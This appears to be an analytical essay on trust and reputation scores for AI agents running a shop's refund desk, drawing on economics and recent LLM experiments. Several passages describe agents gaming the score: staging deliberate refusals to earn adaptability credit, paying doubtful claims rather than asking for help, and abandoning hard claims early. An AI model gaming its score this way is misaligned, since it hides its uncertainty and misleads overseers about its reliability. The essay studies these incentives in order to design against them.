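A trust score that determines which agents get work also affects how they do it. Because a higher score brings more access, an agent that wants access, or a supplier that profits from it, has a reason to produce more of whatever the update rule rewards, whether or not this helps the shop.

### What Progressive Trust encourages

Suppose the refund agent is unsure about a claim at three in the morning. If it sends an urgent request for help and nobody answers, Sato's judgment score receives a strongly negative entry. If it hides its doubts and pays the claim, that score receives no entry. If it also declares high confidence and the gate permits the payment, its self-assessment score rises. Sato penalizes the unanswered request so heavily because it is the riskiest outcome in the protocol, even though the agent did what a careful clerk would do.

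The draft gives no values, so suppose a strong entry counts for 3 points and an ordinary one for 1. An agent that asks about a claim the manager would approve gains 1 point if the manager answers and loses 3 if not. It breaks even only if the manager answers three times out of four. If the manager answers half of the requests at night, each request lowers the agent's score by 1 point on average. The shop could remove this incentive to avoid asking by not counting unanswered requests in the score, while still blocking the payment until somebody replies.

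The 30-second rule against trivial questions also has the side effect of letting an agent protect its score by writing longer questions, since most people need more than 30 seconds to read 150 words.

The adaptability score can reward an agent for provoking refusals. Suppose an agent first submits a refund with the wrong order number and declares a confidence of 0.55. The gate refuses the request, but at that confidence a refusal doesn't affect the agent's self-assessment score. The agent then corrects the number, declares 0.95 and gets permission. It earns the same self-assessment credit as an agent that got the number right the first time, plus credit for adapting. An agent that recovered from only one of two real refusals could stage eight more, recover from them all and raise its recovery rate from 50 to 90 per cent.

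An agent can earn credit for adaptability by submitting requests it expects the gate to refuse, declaring low confidence in them, and then correcting them. Sato concludes that such agents gain nothing, but this is true only of their self-assessment score. Because promotion requires evidence of adaptability, an agent that never makes a mistake might even have to stage some refusals to qualify. One fix is to credit a corrected request only if the agent declared a confidence of at least 0.60 in the original. Each staged refusal would then give the agent a negative self-assessment entry.

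A scoring rule can also discourage difficult work. Sato's effectiveness score treats a session that the agent chooses to close as neutral, but one that runs out of time as mildly negative. An agent can therefore protect its score by giving up on hard claims early. In the simulation by Qi and colleagues, agents were penalised for taking on tasks that did not match their skills. They bid for 92 per cent of tasks in the first round and 55 per cent by the fortieth. Such selectivity is useful when other agents can do the remaining tasks, but a refund desk with only one agent still needs someone to handle the hard claims.

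### Learning and selection

These incentives change an agent's behaviour only if the score reaches the model or someone who can modify the agent. A developer may use the score as a reward in training, or the system may include it in the model's prompt. For example, in the marketplace experiment by Yang and colleagues, models made up fewer product features after receiving a reminder of their falling ratings. A supplier can also edit the agent's prompt until the score goes up.

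Selection can change how a group of agents behaves even if no individual agent changes its behaviour. Suppose the shop runs 20 agents, ten of which ask for help when unsure and ten of which never do. The agents that ask get lower scores because nobody answers at night. Each month the shop retires the five agents with the lowest scores and replaces them with copies of the best. After two months, none of the remaining agents ask for help.

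The shop can tell these effects apart by running the same agent on the same claims twice, once with its score visible and once with its score hidden. If the agent behaves differently, it is responding to the score, and hiding the score may help. If it behaves the same but the mix of agents has changed, the shop needs to change the scoring rule or how it chooses agents.

### When the right action looks bad

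Concern for reputation may drive even an expert who wants to do right by customers to act wrongly. The standard example comes from *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003). Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Reputation in Markets* (2024) sets out the mathematics.

Car owners visit a mechanic one after another. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The owner gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. A good mechanic has the same interests as the owners, while a bad one replaces every engine. Later owners can see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

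Suppose a good mechanic has by chance seen a long run of cars with failed engines, and one more replacement would convince customers that the mechanic is bad. The next car also needs an engine. Replacing it earns the good mechanic 1 now and nothing afterwards. Doing a useless tune-up costs 2 now but proves that the mechanic is good, because a bad one would never do it, and every later job then earns 1. If the mechanic multiplies the value of each later job by a further factor δ, the tune-up pays when

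−2 + δ/(1 − δ) > 1, which gives δ > 0.75

If the right repair gains u and the wrong one loses w, the cutoff is (u + w)/(2u + w).

Customers can foresee that at this point even a good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, so they stay away. The mechanic then loses all business one replacement earlier, and so has reason to do a needless tune-up on the previous customer's car. That customer stays away too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. If customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good, a mechanic with δ above the cutoff never gets any work, however few mechanics are bad. Without that assumption, customers may sometimes hire, but the good mechanic's average payoff approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

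The photo inspector that the shop considered hiring could face the same problem. Suppose some dishonest inspectors call every photograph edited, because this helps shops refuse claims, and customers see only how often each inspector calls a photograph edited. An honest inspector that has received several edited photographs in a row might call the next one genuine, even if it is edited, to protect its reputation.

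In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine identify two conditions behind this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and every action that makes an expert worth hiring must have some chance of being mistaken for a bad expert's. A public marketplace can easily meet both conditions. The shop's own refund agent is in a better position, because the shop eventually learns from the warehouse whether a refund was right. The shop also deals with the agent for months, and Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives.

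An agent that ignores its reputation doesn't have this problem. With the payoffs above, customers always hire if more than a third of mechanics do the right repair regardless of how it looks. A few such mechanics make little difference, because the others are still tempted to do the needless tune-up. A designer who makes an honest agent care about its score may therefore create a distortion that a fixed model would not have.

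Shortening the record does not reliably prevent the bad effect. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, if customers see only a fixed number of recent periods, the effect still occurs when that number is large. A short window avoids it only because customers never learn enough to change their decisions.

### Effort before and after a threshold

Thresholds affect when people make an effort as well as what they do. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) studied this on Stack Overflow, where users earn badges for reaching set numbers of contributions. In the paper's model, each user has a preferred mix of activities, including time away from the site. Departing from that mix lowers the user's utility by an amount that grows with the square of the distance, and a badge raises it at every step after the user earns it. The user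 may also leave for good at each step.

Suppose a user would normally contribute in 20 per cent of steps, has a 1 per cent chance of leaving at each step and values a badge at 0.1 per step. For one kind of contribution, the model implies that the user contributes in 27 per cent of steps when ten contributions short of the badge and 30 per cent when one short. The rate returns to 20 per cent once the user earns the badge.

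Anderson and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of several million users. Users did more of the rewarded activity as they approached a badge, with the largest increase just before they earned it, and some badges had larger effects than others. Users spent more time on the site and also changed what they did there. Anderson and colleagues concluded from the model that a designer should spread badges out and place them surprisingly far away, so that users still have something to work for. This favours raising the refund limit in several stages rather than in a single jump to $5,000.

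The effect may be much less common than these averages suggest. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, fitted a different model to thousands of Stack Overflow users and found that most were indifferent to badges. A rise in activity can appear before a badge without any change in effort, because people are more likely to cross a threshold during a busy spell than a quiet one.

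The shop should expect the same pattern in its own records. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting any refund right, and the shop promotes it when 48 of its last 50 were correct. On average, only 45 of the next 50 will be correct. The agent will seem to have become careless after its promotion, although it had a lucky run before.

For agents that do respond to reputation, the timing of their effort depends on whether successes or failures move the score. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) models a firm whose quality depends on its past investment and whose customers learn about that quality from occasional events. If those events are successes, a firm with a poor reputation has the most to gain from investing, and one with an excellent reputation can invest less. If they are failures, a firm with an excellent reputation has the most to lose. If a single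 failure proves low quality, a firm that fails stops investing permanently.

A refund desk that learns only from complaints resembles the second case. Its worst agents have little reason to improve, so letting them earn points for correct drafts may help. The prediction for the best agents depends on how far their score falls after a failure. In the extreme case, the score falls to the bottom and the best agents have the most to lose, but under AGENTCAP's rule they have the least to lose.

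Effort can also fade because the record is long. Wolitzky illustrates this with economist Bengt Holmström's 1982 model, in which a worker works hard to look talented. If each result is as informative as the employer's initial impression, one result makes up about a tenth of the evidence after ten jobs and a hundredth after 100. Extra effort then hardly changes the employer's opinion. As with the sellers in Cripps and colleagues' model, effort lasts only if the uncertainty is renewed, here by changes in the worker's ability.

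### Refusing to help a bad agent

When agents do favours for one another, the update rule must also account for refusals to help. Indirect reciprocity means helping those known to help others and expecting a third party to return the favour. It can support cooperation between agents that never meet twice, but only if the rule treats justified refusals sensibly.

Suppose an agent that helps loses 1 unit of payoff and the recipient gains 3. In the image scoring model that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1998, an agent's score rises by 1 when it helps and falls by 1 when it refuses, regardless of who asked. In this example, every agent starts at 0 and helps only those with a score of at least 0. In 2004, Ohtsuki and Iwasa compared 4,096 combinations of ways to judge others and ways to act. The eight most successful are called the "leading eight", and all of them let a good agent refuse a bad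 one without losing its good standing. Agent D starts the sequence by refusing someone who deserved help.

| Event | Image scoring | Leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| D refuses a good agent | D falls to −1 | D becomes bad |
| A refuses D because of its record | A falls to −1 | A stays good |
| B meets A | B refuses and falls to −1 | B helps and stays good |
| C meets B | C refuses and falls to −1 | C helps and stays good |

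Under image scoring, one justified refusal leads to a series of further refusals. Image scoring also gives A a reason to help D after all, because refusing saves A 1 but loses A the 3 that B's help would bring. If everyone reasons this way, D keeps receiving help and has no reason to change.

The leading eight avoid this, but they need a log that shows D's standing when A refused, since the refusal itself looks the same whether D was good or bad. The agents must also agree about D. If B has not heard of D's misconduct, B will judge A to be bad. Microsoft's AgentMesh score, which counts cooperation with other agents, would need to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones to avoid punishing agents that turn down suspicious requests.

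Experiments with language models suggest that how agents respond to reputation depends heavily on the model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had models play a repeated game in which one agent decides how much to give another after seeing how that agent recently behaved. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned significantly more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. Results also varied between runs with the same model. These models are older, but the variation is a reason to be cautious about the more recent finding in *CoopEval* that reputation supported cooperation less well than repeated play with the same partner.

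### How language models update trust by themselves

A model that can see a partner's history assesses that partner even without an update rule. Chen (2026) measured this in *Trust Between AI Agents* with a game in which four agents must escape from a room. The password has four parts, each the answer to a puzzle. Each agent has the answer to one puzzle and, for the others, can see only which agents have endorsed an answer. In each round an agent can pass, pay one coin to check a puzzle, or volunteer a password. The right password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents who escape keep their remaining coins.

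Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth, D, followed a script. Chen compared how often each model paid for checks when it could remember earlier games and when it could not. If a model checks less when it can remember that D was reliable, the reduction measures its trust in D.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable partner | After a failure in the first game | Coins per agent with a reliable partner |
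|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 3.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 0.86 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checking and came last in all six scenarios, including the one in which D never failed. It lost mainly because its agents kept checking when somebody needed to volunteer. In the scenarios where D sometimes failed, 99 per cent of its agents' deaths came from rounds without a volunteer, and its agents survived 44 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1's agents.

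Chen links high scores to forming trust, but with a reliable partner, the number of checks explains the results better. Models that made fewer checks always kept more coins. GPT-5.4-mini formed only weak trust but beat both Claude models because it made few checks from the start. The game is designed to favour quick decisions. If waiting carried no penalty and a wrong password killed the whole team, Flash's caution might have been an advantage. The samples were also small, with five runs per model for a reliable partner and ten for each schedule of failures.

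The models applied different update rules. After one failure in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it did without memory, while Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect partner. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed much more of their checking at D, whereas the Claude models kept checking the whole team.

The timing of failures also mattered. When D failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D's puzzle. When D failed in games one and five, the figure was 24 per cent. A Beta mean without forgetting would give these two histories the same score. An organization that gives a model the raw history instead of a calculated score therefore leaves the update rule to the model.

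### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compares trust scores that models calculated themselves with scores calculated by a coded Beta rule. Five agents negotiated over a series of 20 projects, and each deal needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, so a deal without its vote needed the votes of all four honest agents. Every project had at least one deal that all four could accept.

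After each negotiation, the agents scored one another. Under the Beta rule, the model counted good and bad observations, and a program turned the counts into a score. Under the other two methods, the model calculated the score itself, either from a fixed list of five measures or from criteria it chose.

The Beta rule gave the most consistent results across the two main models. In the main setting, honest agents using it gave the saboteur the lowest score in 89.5 to 95.4 per cent of assessments on either model. When agents chose their own criteria, those running on Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about 98 per cent of the time, but those on Grok 4.1 Fast only 75 to 89 per cent. With the fixed list of criteria, the figures were about 96 per cent for Grok and 75 per cent for Gemini. A designer who has not tested a particular model would be safer with the coded Beta rule.

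The Beta scores ranked agents well, but their values would be unsuitable for most gates. The honest agents averaged 0.75 to 0.80. The saboteur still averaged 0.42 to 0.51 because models reported little negative evidence about it. A threshold of 0.8 would have excluded most honest agents, and one of 0.4 would have admitted the saboteur.

Accurate scores did not by themselves produce more deals. The table shows how often negotiations ended in agreement in a second setting, which had fewer hard bargainers:

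| What the agents received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Beta scores | 45.0% | 35.5% |
| Scores from the model's own criteria | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Beta scores and instructions for using them | 46.0% | 68.5% |
| Own-criteria scores and instructions | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| Random scores and instructions | 33.5% | 55.5% |

Scores without instructions never raised agreement significantly in either setting. To find out why, Sarker and colleagues gave the Beta scores that Grok had formed without instructions to Grok agents that had instructions. Agreement rose from 35.5 to 66 per cent, so the scores were good enough, but the uninstructed agents had not used them well. Their reasoning showed that some deals were lost because honest agents saw that the saboteur would vote no and assumed the deal would fail, although the four honest votes were enough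 to pass it. Other deals were lost because agents held out for better terms from a proposer they trusted.

The instructions helped Grok much more than Gemini, which did not improve significantly in the main setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the model that never formed trust in Chen's game. It could evidently identify an untrustworthy partner when asked for a score, but in both experiments it made little use of information about its partners. The shop would do better to enforce a threshold in the gate than to put a score in the prompt and hope the model uses it.

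### How newcomers get a first record

If the shop gives every claim to the agent with the highest score, a new agent never gets the chance to raise its own score. Suppose the established agent is right 90 per cent of the time, and a new one would be right 98 per cent of the time. Their Beta scores are about 0.9 and 0.5, so the shop keeps choosing the worse agent. At 50 claims a day, that agent makes four more mistakes a day on average than the new one would, and the shop can't learn this from its records because the new agent never handles a claim.

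Qi and colleagues rank agents for each task with this formula:

match = a × skill + b × reputation − c × workload

An agent's chance of getting a task is proportional to e raised to this number, so agents with low scores still get some work. The written algorithm, however, gives each task to the agent with the highest chance. A newcomer therefore gets work only when other agents are busier or less suited to the task.

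In the simulation by Qi and colleagues, a few agents dominated at first, but the work later spread out. The standard deviation of workload fell from 58 per cent of the average in the first round to 26 per cent in the last. The workload term is a more likely cause than the reputation system, which Qi and colleagues credit. Final reputations differed by at most 0.13, while one extra task in hand cancels a full point of reputation when workload and reputation are weighted equally. All 20 agents started together with the same reputation, so the simulation does not show what happens to an agent that arrives later.

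The rules for handing out work can be compared by how long a newcomer needs to collect 16 correct refunds, enough for a Wilson bound of 0.8. The table assumes 50 small claims a day, 19 established agents with a score of 0.976, one newcomer at 0.5 and no mistakes:

| Rule | Newcomer's claims per day | Days to 16 correct refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the highest score | 0 | Never |
| Choose at random, in proportion to e^score | 1.6 | 11 |
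| Reserve 10 per cent of claims for newcomers | 5 | 4 |
| Let the newcomer draft every claim alongside the agent in charge | 50 | 1 |

Random choice keeps working when many newcomers arrive, but it also gives work to agents with bad records. An agent with a score of 0.2 would still get 46 per cent as many claims as one with 0.976. Reserving claims for newcomers avoids this, but ten newcomers sharing five claims a day would each need 32 days. The shop would also have to limit the trials per owner, or a supplier could keep getting more under new names.

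The best measured evidence for trial tasks comes from human workers. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly selected workers on an online marketplace and published evaluations of their work. Being hired substantially improved the workers' later employment, and detailed evaluations helped more than brief ones. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment. But an employer that runs a trial pays its full cost, while competitors can use the published evaluation for free, so a marketplace may need to fund the trials itself.

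Drafting is cheaper for software than for people, because a second agent can draft a decision on every claim for little more than the cost of running the model. When its draft matches the decision of the agent in charge, the eventual warehouse verdict applies to both, so a clerk needs to review only the disagreements. Under the Beta rule, failing its first claim lowers a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.33, so a shop that reviewed newcomers after every claim would reject some good agents for one unlucky failure. To treat early mistakes fairly, the shop could instead promise each newcomer a fixed number of drafts and judge them together at the end.
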